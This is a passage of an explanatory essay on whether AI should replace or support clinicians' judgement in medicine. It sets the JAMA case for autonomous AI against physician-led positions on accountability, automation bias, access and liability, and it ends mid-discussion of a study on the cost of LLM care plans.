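# Superintelligent AI and Human Judgement in Medicine: Replacement, Deference and the Clinician's Role

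## What it would mean for AI to replace clinical judgement

Clinical judgement is deciding what to do for a particular patient when the evidence is incomplete and the goals may conflict. Computers have helped doctors with parts of it for decades, mostly with narrow tasks such as flagging dangerous drug combinations. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language, expanded that help after they reached the public in late 2022. They can take a patient's history, list possible diagnoses, propose tests and draft a treatment plan, and in a growing number of studies they have outscored physicians at some of these tasks.

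Some physicians and investors now argue that AI should make many clinical decisions by itself, while the main American physicians' associations hold that a doctor must make the final decision. The two sides disagree about facts, such as whether doctors catch AI's mistakes, and about what a clinical decision involves.

### The steps of a clinical decision

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two hours of pressure in her chest. The doctor first asks when the pain started, whether it spreads to the arm or jaw, whether a deep breath makes it worse, and what medicines she takes. In a talk summarised in the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Towards a Medical Superintelligence*, the Harvard physician Adam Rodman argued that experts tend to reach the right diagnosis faster than novices because they carry "scripts", stores of experience about how each illness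 usually looks. They mix quick recognition with slower analysis, and rely on colleagues' notes and technology as well as their own memory.

The doctor uses the history to build a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the pain: a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta, acid reflux, a strained muscle. The doctor then orders tests, such as an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Each result makes some conditions more likely and others less. Next, the doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug, arrange a procedure to open an artery, keep the woman overnight or send her home. Follow-up shows whether the pain came back and whether the diagnosis was right. A person is also accountable for the result. If the woman goes home and dies that night, that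 person has to explain the decision to her family, the hospital and perhaps a court.

Taking a history, forming a differential diagnosis and reading tests are mostly prediction. A doctor asks, for example, how likely a heart attack is given what they know so far. That question has a right answer, even if nobody learns it until later. Choosing a treatment depends on predictions too, but someone must also decide how bad each possible mistake would be. Deciding whether to order a test involves both prediction and this kind of weighing. A scan has some chance of finding a clot, and someone must decide whether that chance justifies the radiation and the wait.

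Predicting whether the woman is having a heart attack is different from deciding whether to admit her, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *p* be the probability that she is having one, *B* the benefit of admitting her if she is, and *H* the harm of admitting her if she is not. Admission is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). Suppose the tests leave *p* at 3%. If *B* is 49 times *H*, the threshold is 2% and she should stay. But perhaps she looks after a disabled husband who cannot be left alone, so a needless night in hospital would do much more harm, and *B* is only 19 times *H*. The threshold is then 5% and she should go home, even though the prediction has not changed. A more accurate system would give a better estimate of *p*, but that would not settle how *B* compares with *H*.

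In the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) list five cognitive tasks at which they say generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians: eliciting relevant information, establishing a differential diagnosis, specifying tests, prescribing treatment that accords with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. These tasks cover nearly all of the predictive work in the woman's case, but they don't include answering for the result. The fourth also covers some of the choosing, because a guideline records how a panel of experts weighed benefits against harms for patients of a certain kind. A system that follows the guideline adopts the panel's weighing, which may not suit a woman with a husband to look after.

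By contrast, the August 2026 framework from the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society, as Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported it, leaves physicians responsible for integrating evidence, navigating uncertainty, balancing competing risks and fitting the decision to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. AI can clearly help with evidence and uncertainty. The two accounts differ most on who should balance the risks and fit the decision to the patient.

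### Medical superintelligence

The strongest case for replacement concerns a future medical superintelligence, most usefully defined as AI that exceeds the best clinicians across the cognitive work of medicine, not just on one task. Nobody has shown that any system meets this definition. But writers also use the term more loosely, and two prominent uses differ from each other.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), an announcement from Microsoft AI, uses the term in its title but never defines it. It describes a test of diagnosis. King and Nori turned 304 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into stepwise exercises in which a model or a physician sees the first description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests at a virtual price and commits to a diagnosis. Their best system, which made an LLM act like a panel of doctors, solved 85.5%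 of the cases, while 21 practising physicians working without colleagues or textbooks averaged 20%. King and Nori treat superintelligence as a goal and diagnosis as the measure of progress towards it. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, made this explicit when he said he expected models to beat the vast majority of expert clinicians, in any discipline, at diagnosis (quoted in Topol, 2026, *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*). This standard is lower than the definition above because a model could meet it without beating the best experts or doing any clinical work besides diagnosis.

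*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026, treats medical superintelligence as something that still needs a test. Its supplementary tables list eight studies that compared AI with physicians, most of which used written cases or actors in place of real patients, and state that the findings "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care". The tables also list nine benchmarks for different abilities, including avoiding harm, working inside an electronic health record and revising an opinion when new facts conflict with old ones. Doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on another. On a benchmark of harm avoidance, for instance, the safety of 31 models correlated only moderately with their scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge.

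Beating doctors on a test, by any margin, does not amount to medical superintelligence. In a written case, somebody has already decided which details were worth recording. The woman in the emergency department may forget to mention a medicine, or play down her pain because she wants to go home. Bedi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue, in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, that LLMs' near-perfect scores on licensing examinations reflect too little of the complexity and variety of practice. A test of diagnosis also measures only *p*, not *B* or *H*. King and Nori concede much of this. They call for evidence from real clinical settings and write that clinicians' roles are "much broader than simply making a diagnosis".

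The test results still matter. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, grants that such studies miss the breadth and depth of practice, but points out that they isolate a kind of complex reasoning that people used to think only human experts could do.

The term "biomedical superintelligence" can cause confusion. Reis-Filho and Chang, writing in August 2026, use it for a system that generates new biomedical knowledge. Such a system might discover a heart drug and still be no help in deciding whether a particular patient should stay in hospital overnight.

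### Who acts on the answer

A system's authority is separate from its ability, and a hospital could give a mediocre system a great deal of authority. With decision support, AI informs or advises a clinician, for example by showing a 3% risk of heart attack, and the clinician decides what to do. With autonomous AI, the output takes effect without a clinician approving that case.

A person is "in the loop" when they must approve or reject each of the AI's decisions before it takes effect, as when software drafts the woman's discharge order and waits for a doctor's signature. A person is "on the loop" when the AI acts without waiting for approval but the person monitors it and can intervene, as when the software discharges her and a doctor overseeing forty patients at once may or may not notice and stop it. By the definition above, this second arrangement is already a form of autonomous AI,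 although a hospital could truthfully say it has human oversight.

Hybrid care is a broad term for care in which a clinician and an AI both contribute to the same decision. Emanuel and colleagues use it whether the human is in the loop or on the loop, and they expect both arrangements to do worse than AI alone once the AI is consistently better than the human.

Patients seem to care a good deal about whether a doctor oversees the AI. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 American adults, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them, but only 9% would want AI to decide without a doctor's review (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

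### Replacement by rule, by habit and by pressure

AI would most plainly replace clinical judgement if a law, a regulator or a hospital authorised it to act. A policy might let software discharge every chest-pain patient whose estimated risk falls below 2%, for example. American authorities have taken small steps in this direction. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) noted in January that Utah had just started to pilot AI-supported prescribing, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had signalled looser oversight of some decision-support software. But permission to sell a product does not by itself authorise the product to make decisions. The FDA authorised 258 AI medical devices in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but that count doesn't show how many act without a clinician. Rules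 can also prevent AI from replacing clinicians. At least five American states passed laws in 2026 that restrict AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide therapy, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public* (2026).

AI can also replace clinical judgement through habit, without any change in the rules. If the software has been right about the last two hundred chest-pain patients, a doctor may just glance at its recommendation for the next one and sign. She still has the authority to decide but has stopped using it. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong or to do nothing because it gave no warning.

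It is hard to learn how many doctors sign off on AI's advice without thinking by asking them, because those who do may not notice it, let alone report it. In a survey of 650 Russian doctors, according to Sostav's *75% врачей в России используют ИИ в работе*, 59% had reconsidered a decision at least once after consulting AI. That alone doesn't show habitual deference, because a doctor who changes her mind on good advice is exercising judgement. Two thirds said they used AI to check their own thinking, and half said that roughly one answer in every three or four needed substantial correction, which suggests that they were still reading the answers critically.

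A doctor under pressure disagrees with the AI but finds it impractical to act on the disagreement. Suppose she doubts the software's advice to send the woman home. Twelve people are waiting, and an override requires a written justification. If she admits the woman and finds nothing, a manager will see an avoidable cost; if she follows the advice and it proves wrong, she can at least point to the recommendation. Topol, a cardiologist who is hopeful about AI in medicine, warns that administrators could use the time it saves to make clinicians see more patients. Many clinicians have little energy to dispute the software's advice. In a global survey of more than 2,700 clinicians, 44% of doctors reported being too tired to treat patients effectively, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*. KFF describes a new Californian law that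 requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI tools. The law places the duty on the organisations that set staffing and targets, where this kind of pressure usually starts.

Replacement by habit or pressure is harder to detect than replacement by rule because the medical record shows a doctor's signature, just as it would after real deliberation. A law that requires a physician to approve every AI recommendation would therefore prevent replacement by rule but might not prevent the other two.

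### How far clinicians already use AI

The most quoted figure for AI use among American physicians is 81%, from an AMA survey of 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), presents this as the share who use AI in their practices. But in the full results, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the 81% covers "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% who had built at least one AI application into their work with another 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. The most common application was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

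Totals are higher in later surveys, partly because their question is broader. In the survey of 1,007 clinicians that Thompson also reported, 89% had used AI for work in the past year. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, describes another survey in which physicians' use of AI rose sharply during 2026, and many used it for clinical decisions despite doubts about its accuracy.

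Records of clinicians' queries are more revealing than their survey answers. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital examined about 270 million queries to OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, far more often about treatment and management than diagnosis. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors. The counts also don't measure whether patients fared better.

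The AMA's 17% may be an undercount. A doctor who asks which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys might tell a pollster that she was looking up research, but she is also getting advice on treatment. Clinicians often ask such questions about fields other than their own, and about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. This is a sensible use of a reference tool, but doctors are least able to spot a bad answer outside their own field, so they could fall into the habit of deferring to the tool there first.

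### The three positions

Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI should make many clinical decisions alone, because they expect it to do the cognitive work of medicine better than physicians can, even physicians who use AI. The AMA and the American College of Physicians hold that a physician must stay in charge, and the College wants AI "limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". A third position is to divide decisions by risk, so that AI might renew a stable patient's blood-pressure tablets by itself while a doctor decides whether a patient with chest pain can go home.

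## The case for letting AI make clinical decisions alone

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, makes the fullest argument for this position. It has four authors. Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow, are both at the University of Pennsylvania. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, and his son Neal runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI to treat patients.

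Emanuel came to this view late. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Vinod Khosla repeatedly told him at conferences in the 2010s that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and Emanuel always answered that the work was too complex. He began to reconsider when Robert Wachter, chief of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, sent him the manuscript of his book *A Giant Leap*. Wachter predicts that physicians aided by AI will give the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors reviewed the studies published since January 2024 and concluded that AI alone would give better care than physicians aided by AI.

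### The argument in steps

1. Generative AI already matches or beats physicians at the five cognitive tasks, from taking a history to managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, it is also better than a human and AI together, so a doctor who corrects its answers will tend to make them worse.
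4. AI alone will therefore give the best care at these tasks, and systems good enough to do so will probably be ready "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

The step about human review is the most contentious. Wachter already accepts much of the rest. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), an exchange published on his blog, he agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and even that doctors may sometimes get in the way. Emanuel and colleagues go further and treat such interference as normal. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and the history of chess, in which computers eventually surpassed teams of humans and computers.

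Emanuel and Baker-Butler add a moral argument in their reply to Wachter. They compare keeping a doctor in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. They also cite estimates that doctors get about 12 million diagnoses wrong every year and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions are prescribed drugs considered unsuitable for their age. On this view, AI should be compared with ordinary practice, including its mistakes.

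That is a fair standard, but the figures show only that medicine has room to improve, not that AI would make fewer of the same mistakes. The car comparison also depends on counting deaths under both arrangements, and nobody has a comparable count for autonomous medicine. Even the record of human doctors is uncertain. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that "we don't have a good handle" on how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and that researchers need those data for comparison.

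### What the authors exclude and concede

The argument covers only cognitive work. Surgery, childbirth, colonoscopy and interventional radiology (procedures done through small punctures and guided by scans) stay with people because robots cannot yet do them autonomously. The claim about chronic disease is also narrower than it sounds. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), it rests on high cholesterol, osteoarthritis, diabetes and breast cancer.

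They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that LLMs can still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up. They also acknowledge that a few recent studies found physicians matching or beating AI, for example at diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat and at handling cases with atypical features. They make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI currently work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

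According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), these proponents of AI acting alone dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But many of the studies they rely on also tested models that developers have since replaced. This can be consistent if newer models are better at everything the older ones did, because an old model's win would still count, while its loss might not. But that assumes progress carries over to every clinical task, which itself needs evidence.

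### Which steps are facts and which are forecasts

Researchers can test the claim about the five tasks now. In The Blaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026), an internist objects that none of the cited studies is a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial at several hospitals that measured hard clinical outcomes. The demand for clinical outcomes, such as deaths or strokes prevented, is reasonable, but requiring a placebo is too much, since it is hard to see what a placebo for a doctor would be. The cited studies do include a randomised trial of an AI that adjusted insulin doses, but its reported result was how fast patients reached the right dose.

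Even if true, the claim that AI "rivals or outperforms" physicians isn't enough on its own to support the conclusion, because the step about human review applies only where AI is *consistently* better. The paper describes medicine as approaching that point, so its argument depends on AI's advantage over physicians growing.

AI's advantage over doctors is forecast to grow as AI improves and doctors lose skill. Only the first change can benefit patients. Doctors losing skill widens the gap without improving anyone's care, and it leaves patients worse off than before if their AI fails.

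The step about human review is an empirical generalisation, although it can look like a law of logic. In an example Emanuel gave Southwick, an AI is right 99.9% of the time, and the doctors who review its decisions are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the doctor wrongly overrules. Review reduces errors only when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*.

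Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, and a doctor reviewing them corrects half its errors but overrules one in every thousand right answers. If the AI is 99.9% accurate, the doctor corrects 5 errors and introduces about 10, so patients would be better off without the review. If the AI is 95% accurate, she corrects 250 errors and introduces about 10. Review would help even at 99.9% accuracy if she overruled only one right answer in ten thousand. So a doctor who is worse than the AI overall could still improve its answers, provided she knows when to leave them alone. Emanuel and colleagues assume that doctors mostly don't know this, which may be true for only some tasks.

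The 2030 date is a forecast too, and a modest one as worded. The essay's conclusion, quoted by Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, predicts that superior systems will be *ready*, not that hospitals will be using them. "Some" workflows is also easy to satisfy, since a single system that renewed cholesterol prescriptions better than doctors do would arguably be enough. A September article by Emanuel and Baker-Butler commits only to "some" in its title (Emanuel (2026), in *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*). Superior systems in "many" workflows would change the profession, but the case for that forecast is much weaker because it would first require trials across many kinds of care. Emanuel points out to sceptics that less than four years passed between ChatGPT's release and the essay, but faster progress in models doesn't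 by itself make trials in patients faster.

### Whether better tasks mean better care

AI could beat doctors on tests of all five tasks and still give worse care. Researchers often test the tasks separately, while in practice each depends on the one before. For example, a system might diagnose 95% of patients correctly and a doctor 90% when each has a complete history. If the system gets a complete history from 80% of real patients and the doctor from 90%, and an incomplete history always leads to a wrong diagnosis, the system is right for 76% of patients and the doctor for 81%.

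Emanuel and Baker-Butler would reply that AI is also better at taking histories. They cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients by online chat and still recommended better treatments than the physicians did. This is the right kind of evidence because nobody had organized the case information beforehand. But a confused patient brought in by ambulance is a much harder test than a patient who can describe their symptoms in an online chat.

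Care also requires choices that none of the five tasks fully covers, such as whether the woman with chest pain can leave her husband alone overnight. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* raises a related caution, based on medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement.

Care involves more than making predictions and decisions. Clinicians also sit with patients who have learned that they are dying. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, in a commentary on the JAMA essay, grants that patients will always need this but asks how much of it requires an oncologist. He suggests that long conversations about the end of life may take up 5% of an oncologist's week, and that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could have many of them. He imagines that the authors would rather have AI and home visits from a local nurse with a good bedside manner than travel to a specialist's cold clinic.

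Prasad is right that needing a person is different from needing a physician. But these conversations often change the treatment. If the patient tells the nurse that she would rather be at home in the spring than try a third round of chemotherapy, somebody has to decide how that affects her treatment. A nurse who makes that decision is exercising clinical judgement, so AI is no longer making the clinical decisions alone.

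The argument that AI will provide better care because it performs individual tasks better is therefore most convincing when everyone agrees on the goal, cognitive tasks make up nearly all of the care, and mistakes show up quickly. Adjusting insulin towards a target blood sugar comes close to meeting these conditions, but deciding whether a frail man should have heart surgery does not. The argument supports autonomous AI in some workflows but gives little reason to expect it in most.

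### Patients who have no doctor

The argument from access doesn't require AI to outperform doctors, because the fair comparison is with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be none. If a man in a rural county has run out of blood-pressure tablets and his nearest doctor has no appointment for three months, software that handles renewals slightly worse than a careful doctor could still be much better for him than going without.

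The founders of Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah's pilot, make this case most directly. In a blog post reported in Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026), they cite physician shortages and high costs, and argue that the greatest risk is continuing to rely on a system that can't meet demand. They want AI to handle routine tasks so that physicians can concentrate on complex decisions. Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's investment firm, argues that health systems ration medical expertise because it is expensive, which makes it hard to get. Both companies have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them, because anyone can check how long patients wait.

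The argument from shortage is strong for patients who have no doctor, but it gives no reason to take a doctor away from someone who has one. A health system that cut its medical staff and then cited the shortage would be abusing the argument. AI can also be worse than nothing. If software wrongly reassures a man with chest pain, he may stay at home when he would otherwise have gone to hospital. Utah's pilot doesn't yet test the argument well, because a human must approve every renewal in its first phase. The state's medical board still called for the pilot to be suspended, but the agencies in charge declined.

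Access to advice also doesn't guarantee treatment. A patient who learns from AI that she has gallstones may still need a surgeon, and the JAMA article excludes surgery. Axios reports that PitchBook, a financial research company, expects AI to raise health spending for five to seven years because more diagnoses will create more demand for services. If so, patients could get a first opinion sooner but wait longer for the care that follows.

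### The authors' financial interests

Two of the four JAMA authors could profit if autonomous care spreads. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI companies. Southwick reports that Neal Khosla described Curai's founding mission as proving that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine.

However, Curai's present service doesn't match the essay's conclusion. TecnoAndroid reports that Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. In a follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, the elder Khosla acknowledges his investment in Curai. The follow-up says that doctors supervise AI assistants at the start-up, and it calls for experiments with "models that put AI in control". If those succeeded, a company like Curai could presumably treat more patients with fewer doctors.

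Prasad thinks critics make too much of this. He writes that the vast majority of essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, such as doctors who consult for a drug's manufacturer or earn money by implanting a device. He would welcome a rebuttal to every such article from someone without a conflict, if the journal applied the rule to everyone.

He is right about the double standard, but a conflict of interest matters even when it is common. It matters most where readers have to rely on the authors' judgement, such as the decision to set aside the 83-study meta-analysis or the choice of 2030. It matters less for the claim about human review, because anyone can read the experiments behind it.

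Prasad also sees little value in arguing about what AI will do, compared with arguing about what a doctor should do in clinic tomorrow. But medical schools can't wait until they know what AI will do, because a student who started in the autumn of 2026 will graduate in about 2030 and then spend years in specialist training.

### What health systems would have to settle

Emanuel told Southwick that regulation, liability and payment all need answers before AI can spread widely, and that "none of them are set up". Regulators must decide when a system is ready to treat people. With Wachter and Alon Bergman, Emanuel has proposed licensing clinical AI in somewhat the way states license doctors, because they think the existing rules for drugs and devices don't suit general-purpose systems that change over time. Owens reports that the FDA issued a discussion paper in August that considered assessing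 generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians.

Someone must also be responsible for the AI's mistakes, which Emanuel regards as inevitable. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) notes that it is still unsettled how the practice, the physician and the vendor would share the blame. Emanuel expects the public to be less forgiving of a death caused by a machine than of one caused by a person, so autonomous AI may have to be much safer than doctors before people accept it.

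Payment is another obstacle. According to epocrates, reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician, so a clinic that used autonomous AI might have no way to bill for it. Emanuel says that these gaps also hold back trials in real care. That is a problem for supporters of autonomous AI, because regulators and insurers will want evidence from patients before they change the rules, but researchers can't collect it until some of the rules change.

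Medical schools would have to stop training students mainly for tasks that AI does better, and Emanuel wants them to put more weight on empathy and connecting with patients. But he also says that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline. Those doctors would have to keep practising on patients, and if AI is better at the work, the patients set aside for that practice would face a higher risk of error.

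## The case for keeping a physician in charge

People who want a doctor to make the final decision usually argue that patients do best when a doctor works with AI, and that a person has to answer for what happens to a patient. If AI improved until trials showed that more patients survived when software worked alone, the first claim would be false. The second might still stand, but its supporters would have to say how many worse outcomes they would accept to keep a doctor responsible.

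In *A Giant Leap*, Robert Wachter makes the claim about results. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make the claim about responsibility in an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The medical associations draw on both claims, often without separating them.

### A doctor with AI as the best care

Wachter described his idea of an "economy class" in an interview for Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026). He expects a basic level of care like "coach on an airplane". The care would be safe, generally effective and perhaps convenient, but "not that personal". AI would provide it, mainly for vaccinations and common chronic diseases. People who could afford a human would pay extra.

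Wachter thinks doctors add something partly because they know how to use AI tools. In the KFF podcast episode *AI* (2026), he described reading an AI's list of possible diagnoses, finding the top two clever and dismissing the third as crazy. A patient can't easily make those judgments. He told Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) that patients also don't know which facts to type in, whereas doctors learn to reduce a hundred facts to the few that matter.

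Doctors may also know things that nobody gave an AI. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), a physician named Schwamm, who assesses possible strokes, describes reading subtle signs that doctors almost never write down. A doctor with this information can catch some of an AI's errors even if she reasons less well than it does.

These advantages may not last. In his book, Wachter rates diagnosis as high in risk and low in feasibility for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*. But in his September exchange with Emanuel and Baker-Butler, he agreed that AI will ultimately learn to build an accurate "problem representation", the short summary of a messy case that guides a diagnosis. His remaining objection was that they neglect what physicians offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment, which he expects patients to keep valuing.

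That makes his claim about results weaker than it first sounds. He told Tradeoffs that people who pay for human care might get "maybe no greater clinical outcomes". If a doctor working with AI offers patients only more attention and comfort, many will still want that badly when they are ill, but it would be a poor reason for a law requiring a doctor to approve every decision.

Wachter doesn't ask for such a law. He told KFF that calling the doctor-patient relationship "sacred" is a way to end the conversation without data, and he welcomed Utah's experiment with automated prescription renewals. He told Health Populi that one study found a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day just to provide all the recommended preventive care. He wants researchers to test, task by task, whether a doctor helps, and he accepts that on some tasks the doctor may make things worse.

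Wachter's claim depends on clinicians with AI doing better than AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. That gain doesn't support Wachter's claim, because it doesn't compare the teams with AI alone. Fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately.

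The airline comparison also raises the question of who would get coach-class care. Rajiva Gupta, the physician who wrote that Hindustan Times article, says India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. Wachter answers that many Americans without good insurance already can't get an appointment and end up in emergency departments. Sandle (2026), in *AI and healthcare*, suggests that the class of care may matter less than whether AI brings good medical expertise to more people. But a basic service could become an excuse for never giving people anything better, even if it is an improvement on no care.

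### Parsons and Rodman's argument

Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and electronic records. Their argument, as UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) presents it, concerns what happens after the diagnosis:

1. Managing a patient has no single correct answer. Choosing tests, treatments and follow-up means choosing which risks this patient should accept.
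2. Guidelines and trials mostly reflect the kinds of people whom researchers studied. Real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that differ from what a trial measured, so departing from the "technically correct answer" is often good medicine.
3. Someone must answer for that departure.
4. A clinician who will have to answer weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". One who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly.
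5. AI cannot own the outcome, however accurate it becomes, so a clinician must. That ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result.

Suppose, for example, that the woman with chest pain has a 3% risk of a heart attack, and the hospital's guideline is to keep anyone whose risk is above 2%. Her doctor learns about her disabled husband, agrees with her that she should go home, and arranges another blood test for the morning. This departs from the guideline and may well be right. If the woman dies that night, her family can ask the doctor why she let her patient go home, and the doctor can describe what she and the woman discussed.

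The points about guidelines show that someone or something must fit the decision to the patient, but not that it must be a human. Software could ask the woman who she has waiting at home and change its recommendation based on her answer. Parsons and Rodman's case for a physician therefore depends on their claims about being accountable for the decision and having a stake in it.

Their argument could also lead to more errors where AI is more accurate than doctors. In the earlier example of an AI that was right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's review left about five more errors in every 10,000 decisions. Parsons and Rodman could reply that counting errors assumes there was a right answer, which they deny about managing a patient. That reply works for whether the woman should go home, but not for whether her electrocardiogram shows a heart attack. A doctor could accept the software's reading of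 the test and still take responsibility for sending her home, so the argument gives little reason to have doctors double-check every prediction.

### Whether a hospital or developer could answer instead

Patients and their families may want whoever is accountable to explain what happened, pay compensation, face a penalty for carelessness, or prevent the same mistake from happening again. A hospital can usually pay more compensation than a doctor can. If a software fault caused a death, the developer is best placed to correct it for later patients, and an individual doctor can do little to fix it.

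The physician is better placed to explain the decision. If no person considered this woman's case, the hospital can explain why it bought the software and what its discharge policy was, but nobody can say "I judged that she would be safer at home." The software could record its reasons and the hospital's medical director could defend them, which might be enough for some families. Others would want to question the person who made the choice, and a director who learned of the case only after her death did not make it.

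A hospital or developer could meet much, though perhaps not all, of the demand that someone be accountable. But a developer may try to avoid that responsibility. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) mentions vendors whose terms limit their liability.

Holding doctors accountable can be unfair when they have little control. Wachter told Health Populi that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, had pointed out to him that if an AI is right 20 times and then wrong, the physician who had learned to trust it is the one who gets sued. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a *JAMA Health Forum* brief with a similar warning about doctors who must rely on opaque tools and still bear full accountability. In a podcast interview with Wachter in *AI and Healthcare*, a host recalled a dystopian future from Wachter's book in which doctors serve only as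 a shield against liability.

Parsons and Rodman would reject that arrangement, because they require the clinician to keep reasoning about the decision. But their argument then depends on how hospitals work. A doctor with twelve people waiting may glance at the recommendation and sign. Her signature gives the family someone to blame, but she can't honestly explain a judgement she never made. Accountability therefore justifies keeping a physician in charge only where she has the time and skill to think about the case.

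### What a personal stake does to a decision

Parsons and Rodman are surely right that a person who must answer for a decision weighs it differently, but she may not weigh it better. For example, doctors sometimes order tests and procedures mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, a habit known as defensive medicine.

The earlier arithmetic shows how this happens. The benefit of a needed admission (*B*) was only 19 times the harm of a needless one (*H*) because of the woman's husband, which put her threshold, *H*/(*B* + *H*), at 5%. *L* is the harm to the doctor, such as a lawsuit or a damaged career, if she sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. A doctor who counts her own losses along with the patient's will admit when the risk exceeds *H*/(*B* + *L* + *H*). If *L* is 30 times *H*, the threshold falls to 2%. The woman's risk is 3%, so the doctor keeps her in hospital overnight,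 although she would be better off at home.

This happens because the doctor suffers for only one of the two possible mistakes, since a needless admission rarely leads to a lawsuit. If she also suffered for needless admissions, and her losses from both mistakes stayed in proportion to her patients' losses, her threshold would return to 5%. Expecting to see the patient again can have some of this effect. A family doctor will hear next month what happened to the husband and may have to face the woman's anger, whereas an emergency doctor may never see her again. Parsons and Rodman's point about the relationship is therefore more convincing in general practice than in the emergency department, where fear of a lawsuit may be the larger part of the doctor's stake.

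A study in *NEJM AI*, described in TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans*, suggests that software is not immune to defensive medicine, even though it has no career to lose. The researchers gave 20 general-purpose LLMs 200 anonymised notes from clinics and emergency departments and compared the models' care plans with the physicians' own. Other LLMs extracted the orders from both sets of plans and priced them at 2026 rates for Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people.

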